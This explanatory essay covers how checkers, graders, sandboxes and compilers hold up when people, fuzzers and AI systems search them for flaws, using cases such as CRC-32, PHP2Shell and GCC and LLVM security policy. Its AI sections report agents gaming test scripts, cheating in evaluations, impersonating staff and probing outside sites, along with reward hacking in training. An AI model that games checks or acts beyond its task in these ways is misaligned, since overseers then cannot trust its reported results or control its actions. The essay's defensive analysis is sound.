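# Software built for careless users and what happens when AI systems search it for flaws

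## Careless, malicious and optimizing users

A compiler translates the source code a programmer writes into instructions a computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker, often part of the compiler, looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, such as multiplying a number by a name. A proof assistant checks each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, such as which files it can open. A spreadsheet can lock cells and reject values outside a set range. A grader is a program or model that scores submitted work automatically.

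People built most of these tools to catch honest mistakes. A programmer who mistypes a name or a clerk who enters a date in the wrong column wants the check to work and doesn't look for inputs that would get past it. AI systems now do look for such inputs, sometimes because a person asks them to, sometimes because a flaw would let them finish a task with less work, and sometimes because training rewards a high score regardless of how they achieved it. A tool may have worked well for decades partly because nobody searched for its flaws, so we need to ask how well each tool's guarantee holds when its user does.

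### Threat models

A threat model states whom and what a tool should withstand, and what it leaves out. In computer security it usually concerns attackers. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write Internet standards, defines it as a description of the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has: information, computing power and control of the system. In that guide, a threat model serves both to identify the threats that concern the designers and to rule others out of scope, since an attacker with enough dedication and resources can get through nearly any system.

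Their own model of the Internet does both. It assumes that nobody has broken into the computers at either end of a conversation, and it gives the attacker almost complete control of everything in between, including the power to read, remove, change or forge messages. Such exclusions can need revisiting as conditions change. Arkko and Farrell (2020) revisited this one in *RFC 3552 additions*, a draft that proposed extending the model.

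Tools for catching mistakes have threat models too, though only some makers write them down. For example, the documentation of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, compares its permission system to a seat belt, and the documentation of the proof assistant Lean distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones.

A careless user wants the right result and makes mistakes unrelated to the tool's flaws. A malicious user intends to deceive the tool or harm its owner. An optimizing user is a person or program that tries many inputs and keeps whatever scores best, with or without intent to deceive.

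The optimizing user is the least familiar of these. Suppose an engineer wants to speed up a program and writes a script that makes random changes to it, runs the tests, and keeps any change that passes and saves time. One change deletes the code that handles empty files. The tests include no empty file, so the program passes, runs faster, and goes into use. Nobody intended to cheat the tests, but the outcome is the same as if someone had. Researchers call it reward hacking when an optimizer scores well on a grader by means the grader's designers did not intend.

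"Careless", "malicious" and "optimizing" describe roles more than types of person. A student who makes a careless mistake in the first week of a course can become an optimizing user on the night of the deadline by submitting two hundred small variations to the automatic grader. An AI system can also fill any of these roles.

### The example of a checksum

A checksum is a short value that a sender computes from a piece of data and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the computation, and a mismatch reveals damage. In a toy version, the check value is the last digit of the sum of all the digits. The digits of 4718 add up to 20, so its check value is 0. If interference turns 4718 into a random number, the check value will still match about one time in ten. But a person who wants a larger number can deliberately choose one that matches, such as 9001, whose digits add up to 10.

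CRC-32, a cyclic redundancy check common in networks and file formats, does the same job much better. It treats the data as a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial, and keeps the remainder as a 32-bit check value. It catches every burst of errors up to 32 bits long and misses about one in 2^32 (4.3 billion) random corruptions.

Real accidents do not always follow that model. *Performance of Checksums and CRC's over Real Data* (Stone, Greenwald and colleagues, 1998) reports that earlier analyses had assumed evenly distributed data, but that the checksums of small pieces of real files bunched together. *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (Stone and Partridge, 2000) reports that about 1 Internet packet in 30,000 failed the TCP checksum, even on links where the CRC should have caught all but 1 error in 4 billion. Much of the damage came from sources that a check on a single link cannot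 detect. So even for accidents, the figure of one in 2^32 applies only to the kinds the designers had in mind.

Against someone who may choose the bytes, the figure has no meaning. CRC-32 is linear, which means that, up to a fixed constant, the checksum of two messages combined bit by bit equals the combination of their checksums:

c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y)

Anyone can therefore use a little algebra, without any search, to calculate how a change to the data will alter the check value and choose another change that cancels the effect.

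CRC-32 is a sound checksum for detecting random noise, but the designers of WEP, the original encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, relied on it to stop people from tampering with messages. In 2001 Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that an attacker could alter encrypted messages while keeping the checksum valid, without knowing the secret key. They granted that CRC-32 made sense as an engineering choice because it was fast and easy to implement.

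A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 also reduces data of any length to a short value, but its designers assumed from the start that an opponent picks the data. The best practical way known to find an input with a given SHA-256 value is to try inputs until one matches, which takes about 2^256 tries. But a hash protects a file only if the opponent cannot also replace the stored hash value, because someone who can change both can compute a new hash for the altered file. Borisov and colleagues therefore recommended a message authentication code, which is a check value that depends on a secret key as well as on the message.

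### The arithmetic of rare flaws

The input space of a tool is the set of everything that someone could give to it. Suppose that a fraction p of those inputs triggers a flaw. One random input misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, and N independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them hits is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pN), so only the product of p and N matters. If one input in a billion triggers the flaw (p = 10^-9), the values are as follows.

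| Tries (N) | Chance of hitting the flaw | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 17 minutes |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 28 hours |
| 1 billion | 63% | 12 days |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 116 days |

An office may take years to give a tool a million ordinary inputs, and its staff would then reasonably conclude that the tool works. A program can try a billion inputs in under two weeks.

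The formula also assumes that the searcher picks inputs blindly. Someone who has read the tool's source code and spotted the flaw needs only one try. Feedback during the search can also greatly reduce the number of tries. If a flaw appears only when three independent conditions hold, and one input in a thousand meets each condition, a blind search takes a billion tries on average. But if the searcher can tell when a condition holds, from a different error message, a longer running time or a partial score, they can meet one condition, keep it, and work on the next, which takes about 3,000 tries in total.

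SarWiki's *Passwords* describes how a guesser on Tenex, an operating system for the PDP-10 computer, could confirm a password letter by letter. For eight letters from an alphabet of 26, guessing the whole password takes about 104 billion tries on average, while guessing it one letter at a time takes about 104. The attack on WEP included a similar leak. Whether a receiver acknowledged an altered message revealed one bit of the hidden text, and an attacker could repeat this to recover nearly all of it. A grader that returns a percentage score deliberately gives this kind of feedback because learners need it.

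The share of accepted answers that are genuine also depends on how hard the task is to solve properly. If one try in a million solves it properly and one in a billion triggers a flaw in the checker, 99.9% of accepted answers are genuine. On a much harder task, where only one try in a trillion succeeds properly and the same flaw is just as rare, 99.9% of accepted answers are false. If the task is impossible, all of them are. Long experience with a checker on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to whether an accepted answer to a very hard one is genuine.

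Repairing flaws as they turn up gives limited protection. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) describes a large product with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of use. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with ten million hours of testing finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the defender has probably not found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's text has 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what these inputs yield.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find one, still far fewer than the defender's ten million. This advantage depends on there being very many separate bugs, so a single repair that removes a whole class of them, such as a new compiler that prevents one common kind of memory error, reduces it more than extra testing does.

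### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Most reliability engineering deals with chance. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts this with programming when an opponent controls part of the system. Murphy's computer, named after the saying that whatever can go wrong will, suffers from what Schneier calls random errors and mistakes in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001). Satan's computer gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

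Their evidence came from cryptographic protocols, exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which computers identify one another and agree on keys. These protocols are hard to get right even though they are so short. Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco published one in the early 1980s with a serious flaw that nobody noticed for over a decade. A signed message did not name its intended recipient, so the recipient could pass it on to a third person and pose as the sender. A flaw in another protocol, which Needham himself had designed with Michael Schroeder, lasted seventeen years. Ordinary use was unlikely to expose either flaw, because honest participants have no reason to send the messages that reveal it.

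Anderson and Needham drew a principle of explicitness from such cases. Messages should state whom they concern and when they apply, and designers should state their starting assumptions and goals. Otherwise designers may protect the wrong thing. The makers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of money on each token but not the tariff code. Tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit kept a meter running almost for ever.

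An optimizing user falls between a careless user and a malicious one. Each attempt may be as undirected as a random fault, but keeping the results that score best selects for the tool's errors, much as a deliberate search for them would.

Goodhart's law is the general form of this effect. The economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Marilyn Strathern, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, generalized this to say that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, only one of which involves another agent with different goals. In the simplest, the measure equals the true goal plus random error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a large error.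 If merit and error both follow bell curves of the same width, then for a candidate who scores ten points above average, five of those points are, on average, error. Selection can also reach extremes where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds, or a person can change the measure directly without advancing the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that harder selection stays useful when extreme merit is more common than extreme error, and becomes useless or even harmful as extreme errors come to dominate.

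### Soundness, false acceptance, escape hatches and the trusted core

A checker is sound if it never accepts what its rules forbid. For example, if a type checker is sound and its rules forbid adding a number to a name, no program that passes it ever attempts such an addition. A checker that rejected every program would also be sound, but it would be useless. Soundness covers every possible input, so it does not depend on who picks the inputs. In the formula above, soundness makes p equal to zero, so the number of tries no longer matters.

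A false acceptance occurs when a tool passes something that its makers built it to reject. For example, a grader that tests sorting programs on three lists will pass a program that stores the three correct answers and cannot sort anything else. The grader's code may contain no bugs. The fault is in the specification, the formal statement of what a program or proof should achieve, which here consists of only three examples. Soundness does not prevent false acceptances when the specification leaves out something its owner wanted.

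An escape hatch is a documented way to switch off a check for part of a program or proof. In Python, a programmer can end a line with the comment "type: ignore", and type checkers will suppress errors about that line. Programmers need this when they know something that the checker cannot infer, and few people type it by accident. A search that keeps whatever passes can keep code that passes only because of this comment, so an owner who relies on the check has to look for the comment separately.

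A sandbox is a security boundary only if its maker promises to treat any way across it as a vulnerability. A sandbox without that promise may still stop accidents well, but if someone finds a way around it, the maker may not intend to fix the problem.

The trusted core of a tool is the code that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. Suppose a large, badly tested program searches for the factors of a long number. A few lines of code can multiply the factors it proposes and compare the product with the original, and only those lines need to be right. Many proof assistants work the same way, with a proof kernel that checks each finished proof no matter what produced it. Anderson listed a small critical part among the ways to avoid the problem his arithmetic showed, because people can hope to find all the bugs in something small. He doubted that the makers of commercial platforms would supply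 one soon, since it would make applications harder to develop and drive developers away.

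## How AI systems search for inputs that break a tool

An AI system may search for a tool's flaws at a person's request, in the course of other work, or because training rewards it. These cases differ in who intended the search, if anyone did, and in who is likely to notice it.

### Requests, side effects and training

In July 2026 Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for a serious flaw in the core code of WordPress, a program for building websites. Cyber Security News reports that Kues told the model not to consult the internet or the project's record of changes, so that it could not find the flaw by comparing old code with repaired code. The model found one by analysing the code. The instructions for a defensive search and a criminal one can be nearly identical. In such cases the person directing the model decides the purpose of the search,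 is the first to learn of the flaw, and can report it to the maker, sell it or use it.

An agent, a model that carries out tasks by running programs and visiting websites, can find a flaw without being told to look for one. Suppose an employee asks an agent to get a program through its tests, and the agent finds a setting that makes the test script report success whatever the program does. Changing the setting finishes the task, but not in the way the employee wanted. The employee may see only that the tests passed, so someone has to read the record of the agent's actions to find out what happened. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. It also disclosed that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine test.

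The target's owners may have no connection with the task. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI described three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated staff during another organisation's evaluation. The agents reached no private data.

Reinforcement learning can act as a search for flaws in a grader, even if neither the developers nor the model intend it. The model makes many attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the grader and gets full marks, while honest attempts mostly fail. If each round of training doubles the odds of the exploit, more than half of all attempts will use it after 14 rounds. The average score rises just as it would if the model had learned the task, so this looks like progress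 unless the developers read the attempts or keep a separate test that isn't used in training.

### From random characters to reading the code

Automated searching is much older than these models. *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1990) began on a stormy night, when one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line. Rain on the line put stray characters into the commands, and programs crashed. The three researchers then deliberately fed random characters to the standard Unix utilities, which are small programs for everyday jobs such as sorting or searching text, and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or hung.

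Miller and colleagues used random characters to crash between 25% and 33% of the utilities on every version of Unix they tried. Their earlier report on the work, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities* (1989), covers almost 90 utilities on each of six versions, one of which had been through commercial product testing. People used these programs every day and generally assumed they were reliable, but ordinary users hardly ever enter the kind of input that random characters produce.

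The method, which its inventors called fuzz testing or fuzzing, was still finding flaws thirty years after it became public. For *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), researchers who had run similar studies in 1995, 2000 and 2006 updated the simple tools and ran them again. They found failures in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux (12%), 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%) and 12 of 76 on macOS (16%), somewhat more than in the three earlier studies.

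Blind fuzzing has two weaknesses. Most programs reject random characters almost at once, so the test rarely reaches the code deeper inside. It also detects only crashes and hangs. A type checker that accepts a bad program neither crashes nor hangs, so finding the error requires an independent way to determine the right answer. For example, people who test compilers with random programs compare the results of several compilers.

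Coverage-guided fuzzing deals with the first weakness. The fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches a new part, and changes it further. Suppose a program reads only files that begin with a particular four-byte signature. Random bytes match it about one time in 4.3 billion. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can find them one at a time, as with the Tenex password. It then needs about a thousand tries, provided it changes the right byte each time.

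A model that reads the source code can often find flaws without the incremental feedback that guides a fuzzer. It may find that one part of a program assumes a number is never negative while another part lets the user supply it. It can then write an input to test for a flaw, run the program, and revise its hypothesis if nothing happens. Skilled people have long worked this way, but their time is scarce. The approach helps most with flaws that appear only when several unlikely conditions hold at once, because a fuzzer gets no feedback for meeting only some of them. It also helps with flaws that cause no crash, because a model can compare a description of what a checker should reject with what the code does.

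The two methods combine well. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a researcher gave a Claude agent a weekend to test lean-zip, a compression program that ten other agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The researcher first removed the proofs and documentation, in case Claude gave up after reading that the code had no bugs. Claude started 16 fuzzers, wrote 48 test files based on known flaws in similar software, and added tools that detect memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program 106 million times, or roughly 1,500 times a second.

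The AI systems that searched lean-zip found no memory errors in its verified code. They did find one in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted core of every Lean program, and they found a way to crash the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archives. The proofs held for the code they covered, but the AI systems could also search the code outside it.

### What a search costs

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. For Epoch AI, they worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) puts the fall at about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original price remains after a year (0.53^4).

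In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold, far more than the 47-fold or so that the average rate gives over 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower average of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites estimates of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

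These figures suggest how many more attempts a fixed budget may buy, though none of them measures the price of finding a flaw. Suppose that one careful attempt in 10,000 finds a particular flaw, and that a budget pays for 100 attempts. The chance of success is 1%. If attempts become 13 times cheaper each year, the same budget gives a 12% chance after one year and an 82% chance after two. Running the tool under test does not get cheaper at that rate, so the gain is smaller when most of the budget goes to running it.

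The models have also become more capable. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no way in planted by the institute. Both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

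According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Tests on real software and hardware show a smaller advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that require finding new flaws. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

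### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Constantin reports in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the flaws let a stranger run code on almost any server that used PHP, and that each had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The security firm Calif had found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Some weeks later Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently, using Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol among other tools.

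People had twice come close to finding these vulnerabilities before. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) recounts that in 2020 a user reported that PHP could run out of memory and fail to clean up its temporary files, but little came of the report. Auditors rediscovered the problem in 2024 but did not prove it was exploitable, so the fault remained. Leaving it was reasonable for careless users, who would seldom trigger it and would lose little if they did, but someone who could choose the input was able to build an attack from the same kind of failure.

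Cybersecurity agencies in the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline even before the repairs were ready. By 22 October the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reports that a count from the same day found more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions and about one million on repaired ones.

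By the afternoon of 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation or any successful attack on a real organisation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes successes only against decoy servers, which a researcher had set up to favour the attacker. Two days later, the monitoring firm GreyNoise recorded the first successful attack on its own decoys. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts on its sensors since 21 October and two successes, both by the same attacker.

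A defence that long predated the flaws made them harder to exploit. Most modern systems place a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, and an attack that works in a laboratory can fail when it has to guess those positions. Researchers at the firm VulnCheck still found a way past the defence, though they told Greig that doing so was "far from trivial". The head of another firm, Trail of Bits, described an unpublished attack that worked on standard configurations.

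The security researcher James Pavur tested how far AI would help people without such skills. He put the key to $500 of bitcoin on an unpatched PHP server and invited the public to take it (Pavur, *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, 2026). Tens of thousands of people tried. Two got the server to run the program that could read the key, and only one obtained the key. Pavur concluded that relatively unskilled attackers with AI and the source code could not yet exploit flaws of this kind. His sample was large, but the prize was small and the contest lasted little more than a day.

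### Expert hints and false alarms

Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI. Its researchers succeeded within days once they asked questions based on a flaw that Stefan Esser, a PHP security specialist, had found in 2004. According to the firm's write-up, they used only generally available models, and knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. An AI audit may therefore find nothing only because nobody asked the right question. But hints are not always necessary. Wiz found the same flaws independently, and Kues gave his model a goal without pointing it to a particular weakness in WordPress.

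False alarms are a separate problem. VulnCheck's Spencer McIntyre told Greig that many of the attack programs that circulated after the PHP announcement were "garbage and nonfunctional". The security firm Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. SC Media UK reports that another firm, Palo Alto Networks, withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. Analysts had to examine each of these claims while administrators were deciding whether to shut down their websites.

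A tool's maintainers have to do the same sorting whenever someone sends them the output of a search. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-written reports in a month, five describe real flaws, and each report takes two hours to check. The maintainers spend 200 hours checking, or 40 for each real flaw, before they repair anything. Cheaper models reduce the sender's costs, but the checking takes just as long. A sender can do much of this work for the maintainers by including an input that makes the program fail, as Claude's fuzzers did for the Lean runtime, because a maintainer can then run it to confirm the failure. Repairs still take time, and PHP's maintainers had to issue them for four versions of the language at once.

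Even a failed search can cause problems for the target's owner. In the ten hours for which Pavur had reliable records, his server received more than 13 million requests. PHP crashed about 2,075 times over the whole contest, and the hosting company took the site down twice, once because it suspected someone was trying to overload the site.

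## Compilers: trusted source code and untrusted source code

A compiler takes source files and a set of options and produces a program. It first copies in any other files that the source names, then checks that the combined code follows the rules of the language and translates it into a simpler intermediate code. An optimizer rewrites this code repeatedly to make the program faster or smaller, and a code generator turns the result into instructions for a particular processor. GCC and LLVM are the two main open-source compiler families. LLVM supplies the optimizer and code generator for compilers of several languages, including Clang for C and rustc for Rust.

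Source code can harm the computer that compiles it, for example by triggering a memory error in the compiler. The compiler can also emit a program that behaves differently from its source, which is called a miscompilation. Sometimes the compiler removes a safety check that the programmer wrote, even though it follows the rules of the language exactly.

### Undefined behaviour

The C standard leaves some situations without any meaning. Reading through a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, is one of them. Letting a signed integer grow too large for its type is another. Programmers call this undefined behaviour. The standard allows anything to happen once a program reaches such a situation, so an optimizer may assume that no program ever does. Here is a standard example:

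```c
int read_value(int *p) {
    int value = *p;
    if (p == 0)
        return -1;
    return value;
}
```

The second line reads the number stored at address p, and the third checks whether p is null. The programmer put them in the wrong order. If p were null, the read would be undefined, so the optimizer may assume that p is not null and the check can never succeed. It can then delete the check without changing any behavior the standard defines. On a desktop computer, the read would normally crash the program anyway. On some embedded processors, the read succeeds and the program continues with the bad pointer the check was meant to catch.

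Overflow checks can disappear in the same way. A programmer may test whether x + 10 < x, which for a signed integer can only be true after an overflow. The optimizer may treat the test as always false and remove it.

These assumptions let compilers produce faster code, and they cause no problems for a programmer who follows the rules. But the C standard lists more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour, and a careless programmer can easily trigger one.

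### Security bugs from correct compilers

In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues collected real cases in which a correct optimization introduced a security bug into a program. They began with 10,777 reports to the GCC and LLVM bug trackers and almost a million change logs from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They filtered these down to 4,827 candidates and spent about 1,500 person-hours reading them and trying to reproduce the bugs. They confirmed 122 bugs of 48 types and reproduced 34 of the types.

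| What the compiler did | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted code needed for security | 60 | A null check disappears |
| Introduced unsafe instructions | 25 | A faster way of reading memory crashes some processors |
| Left sensitive data exposed | 21 | The code that wipes a password disappears |
| Changed the order of operations | 10 | A division moves ahead of the check for zero |
| Changed how long code takes | 5 | A comparison of secrets stops at the first mismatch |
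| Added side effects inside the processor | 1 | The processor reads data before a bounds check finishes |

Xu and colleagues trace the bugs to two causes. In 95 of them, the compiler assumed something the programmer did not, such as the absence of undefined behaviour. The other 27 involved something C cannot express. For example, C has no way to mark data as secret, so the compiler can treat an instruction to overwrite a password that the program never reads again as unnecessary. The comparison that stops early has the same effect as the password check on Tenex, because its running time shows how much of a guess was right.

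Programmers often don't know about these assumptions. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C. About 90% knew what undefined behaviour was, but only 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 42% knew that this assumption could create security bugs. The researchers recruited through four universities, four companies, compiler developers and personal recommendations, so the figures may not hold for programmers in general, who probably know less. On a scale of responsibility for such bugs from 1 (the programmer) to 9 (the compiler), the respondents' average answer was 5.8.

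Turning off optimization fixed only 68% of the reproduced cases in GCC and 80% in Clang, and it made programs take about three times as long to run. Tricks in the source code can stop working when the compiler changes. Linux developers introduced a special function for wiping secrets because GCC had removed calls to the ordinary one, and they later had to repair the new function once for GCC and once for Clang.

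### The GCC debate of 2023

GCC's developers do not treat most of these cases as security bugs. Under GCC's security policy, a compiler fault is a potential security issue only if it adds a vulnerability that was not in the source. The source must also be trusted and follow the language standard or GCC's documented extensions. The policy specifically excludes secrets that remain in memory after the source tries to wipe them, and changes the optimizer makes to the code's timing.

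The policy also warns that compiling untrusted source code can lead to "arbitrary code execution and unconstrained resource consumption". It tells users to compile such code in a sandbox. The developers settled on this wording after a long argument on their mailing list in August 2023.

Ian Lance Taylor pointed out that some command-line options make GCC run other people's code by design. Biener (2023), in *[RFC] GCC Security policy* replied that anyone who runs an arbitrary command line from the internet gets what they deserve. Jakub Jelinek worried about the workload, because people who fuzz compilers find many inputs that crash them or make them run for a very long time. If each one counted as a security bug, the project might have to release a new compiler every week. Paul Koning agreed that such crashes were not security bugs, but thought a compiler should still be robust against bad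 input, with a sandbox as a second layer of protection.

The main dispute was over the word "trusted". A source file can make the compiler include any file that the compiler's user has permission to read, and the compiler cannot determine whether the inclusion is legitimate. Poyarekar (2023) argued that source code has to be trusted because only a person reading it, not a program, can check whether it is safe in this sense.

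Alexander Monakov accepted the premise but objected to a rule that all source code must be trusted. He asked what was wrong with giving untrusted code to a compiler in a sandbox. He thought the rule would suggest that people with untrusted code should look for another compiler, and would make users responsible for a check that nobody could teach them to do. He considered it fair to ask them to use a sandbox, because many kinds exist and users can choose one that suits their threat model.

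Poyarekar answered that the practical effect was much the same, since users had to protect themselves either way, but he was happy just to ask them to sandbox the compiler. The adopted policy follows Monakov on untrusted source. The definition of a security bug still uses Poyarekar's word and covers only trusted source.

A few months earlier, in a similar discussion about GCC's companion tools, Delorie's *RFC* (2023) had distinguished trusted code from well-behaved code. Code may behave well or badly whether or not you trust its source. Anyone can send patches to the public mailing list for glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, and the maintainers build them automatically in a tight sandbox.

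Delorie's distinction is useful for code written by AI agents. A company may trust the maker of an agent and still not know what is in the thousands of lines that the agent compiled overnight. An agent that can choose the compiler's options can use one of them to load and run its own code, without having to find a bug. The sandbox therefore has to enclose the whole build, including its scripts and settings.

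### LLVM's policy

LLVM's developers also leave malicious source code out of their threat model. Their policy used to list no part of the project as security-sensitive, the label for parts whose flaws may need a private report and a coordinated repair. In July 2025, *Improve description of what is considered a security issue* (Beyls, 2025) replaced this with a more detailed list. If a malicious C or Rust file makes the compiler run an attacker's code, the project treats that as an ordinary bug. Its stated reasons are that nobody has hardened these parts of LLVM and that building untrusted code usually involves running other tools that can do harm more easily.

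Under the same change, most miscompilations are not security-sensitive, but one may be if there are clear signs that it makes the resulting program much easier to exploit. Parts of the runtime libraries, the ready-made code that compiled programs use as they run, are also security-sensitive. GCC's policy on miscompilations is broader, since it covers wrong code that causes a crash or a severe slowdown. It is also more explicit about isolation. An early draft of LLVM's new text recommended an external sandbox for untrusted input, but the adopted version did not.

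The exception for miscompilations came out of the discussion of the LLVM Security Response Group's *Improving documentation of what is considered a security issue in LLVM*. Someone asked what would happen if an optimization wrongly removed a length check from innocent code. The group's representative recalled one somewhat similar report, from 2021, and perhaps one or two others in about five years. Another participant argued that the project should not treat every miscompilation as a security issue just because somebody could probably write an artificial program to make it exploitable. This argument is sensible if programs trigger compiler bugs only by accident, but weaker if someone can choose the code.

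### Random programs and verified compilers

People were searching for compiler bugs long before language models could help. The best-known tool is Csmith, which Yang, Chen and colleagues described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith generates random C programs that avoid undefined behaviour. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. A program without undefined behaviour should print the same checksum whichever compiler is used, so different checksums meant at least one compiler was wrong.

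"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

The researchers also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had used a proof assistant to prove most of it correct. Their theorem was that if the source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program does only what the source allows. Csmith found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but after about six years of processor time it had found no wrong results from the verified optimizations. Random testing could not have proved the theorem, but it gave independent evidence that the theorem described the real compiler.

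Proving a whole compiler correct takes years, and the proof must be updated whenever the compiler changes. Translation validation takes less work because it checks each translation the compiler produces rather than the compiler itself. This resembles the earlier example of checking the factors of a long number.

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks LLVM's optimizations one function at a time. The tool turns the function's intermediate code before and after an optimization into logical formulas. It then uses an automatic solver to search for an input on which the new version does something that the old version does not allow. Such an input is a counterexample that shows the optimization is wrong. If the solver proves that none exists, the optimization was correct for that function. Alive2 unrolls loops only a limited number of times, so it can miss a bug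 that appears in a later iteration.

The researchers ran Alive2 over LLVM's own tests and found 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by the time of publication. The work also led to eight corrections to the manual that defines LLVM's intermediate code. A validator depends on that definition, so Alive2 would approve the deletion of the null check in the example above, which the rules permit. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) applies language models and the proof assistant Lean to the same task.

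### Language models as compiler testers

Language models can write test programs that look more like human code than Csmith's do. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) describes LegoFuzz, which combines small functions written by a language model into larger programs. GCC's developers fixed all 18 of the bugs reported to them, and LLVM's fixed 38 of 40. Nearly half of the reported bugs were miscompilations. The bugs appeared only when features from several functions were combined, and testing the functions one at a time found none.

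A tester of this sort can be very simple. The one in *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (Italiano and Cummins, 2025) uses fewer than 150 lines of code to look for programs that compilers make larger than necessary. Italiano and Cummins adapted it from C and C++ to Rust and Swift by changing little more than the compiler and the opening prompt. They reported 24 confirmed bugs, which waste space but do not produce wrong results.

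Fixing compiler bugs was harder for AI agents than finding them, at least in early 2026. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to fix 334 known crashes and miscompilations in LLVM's optimizer. The leading models of the time correctly fixed fewer than 21% of them. Newer models may do better.

### Triggering a compiler bug on purpose

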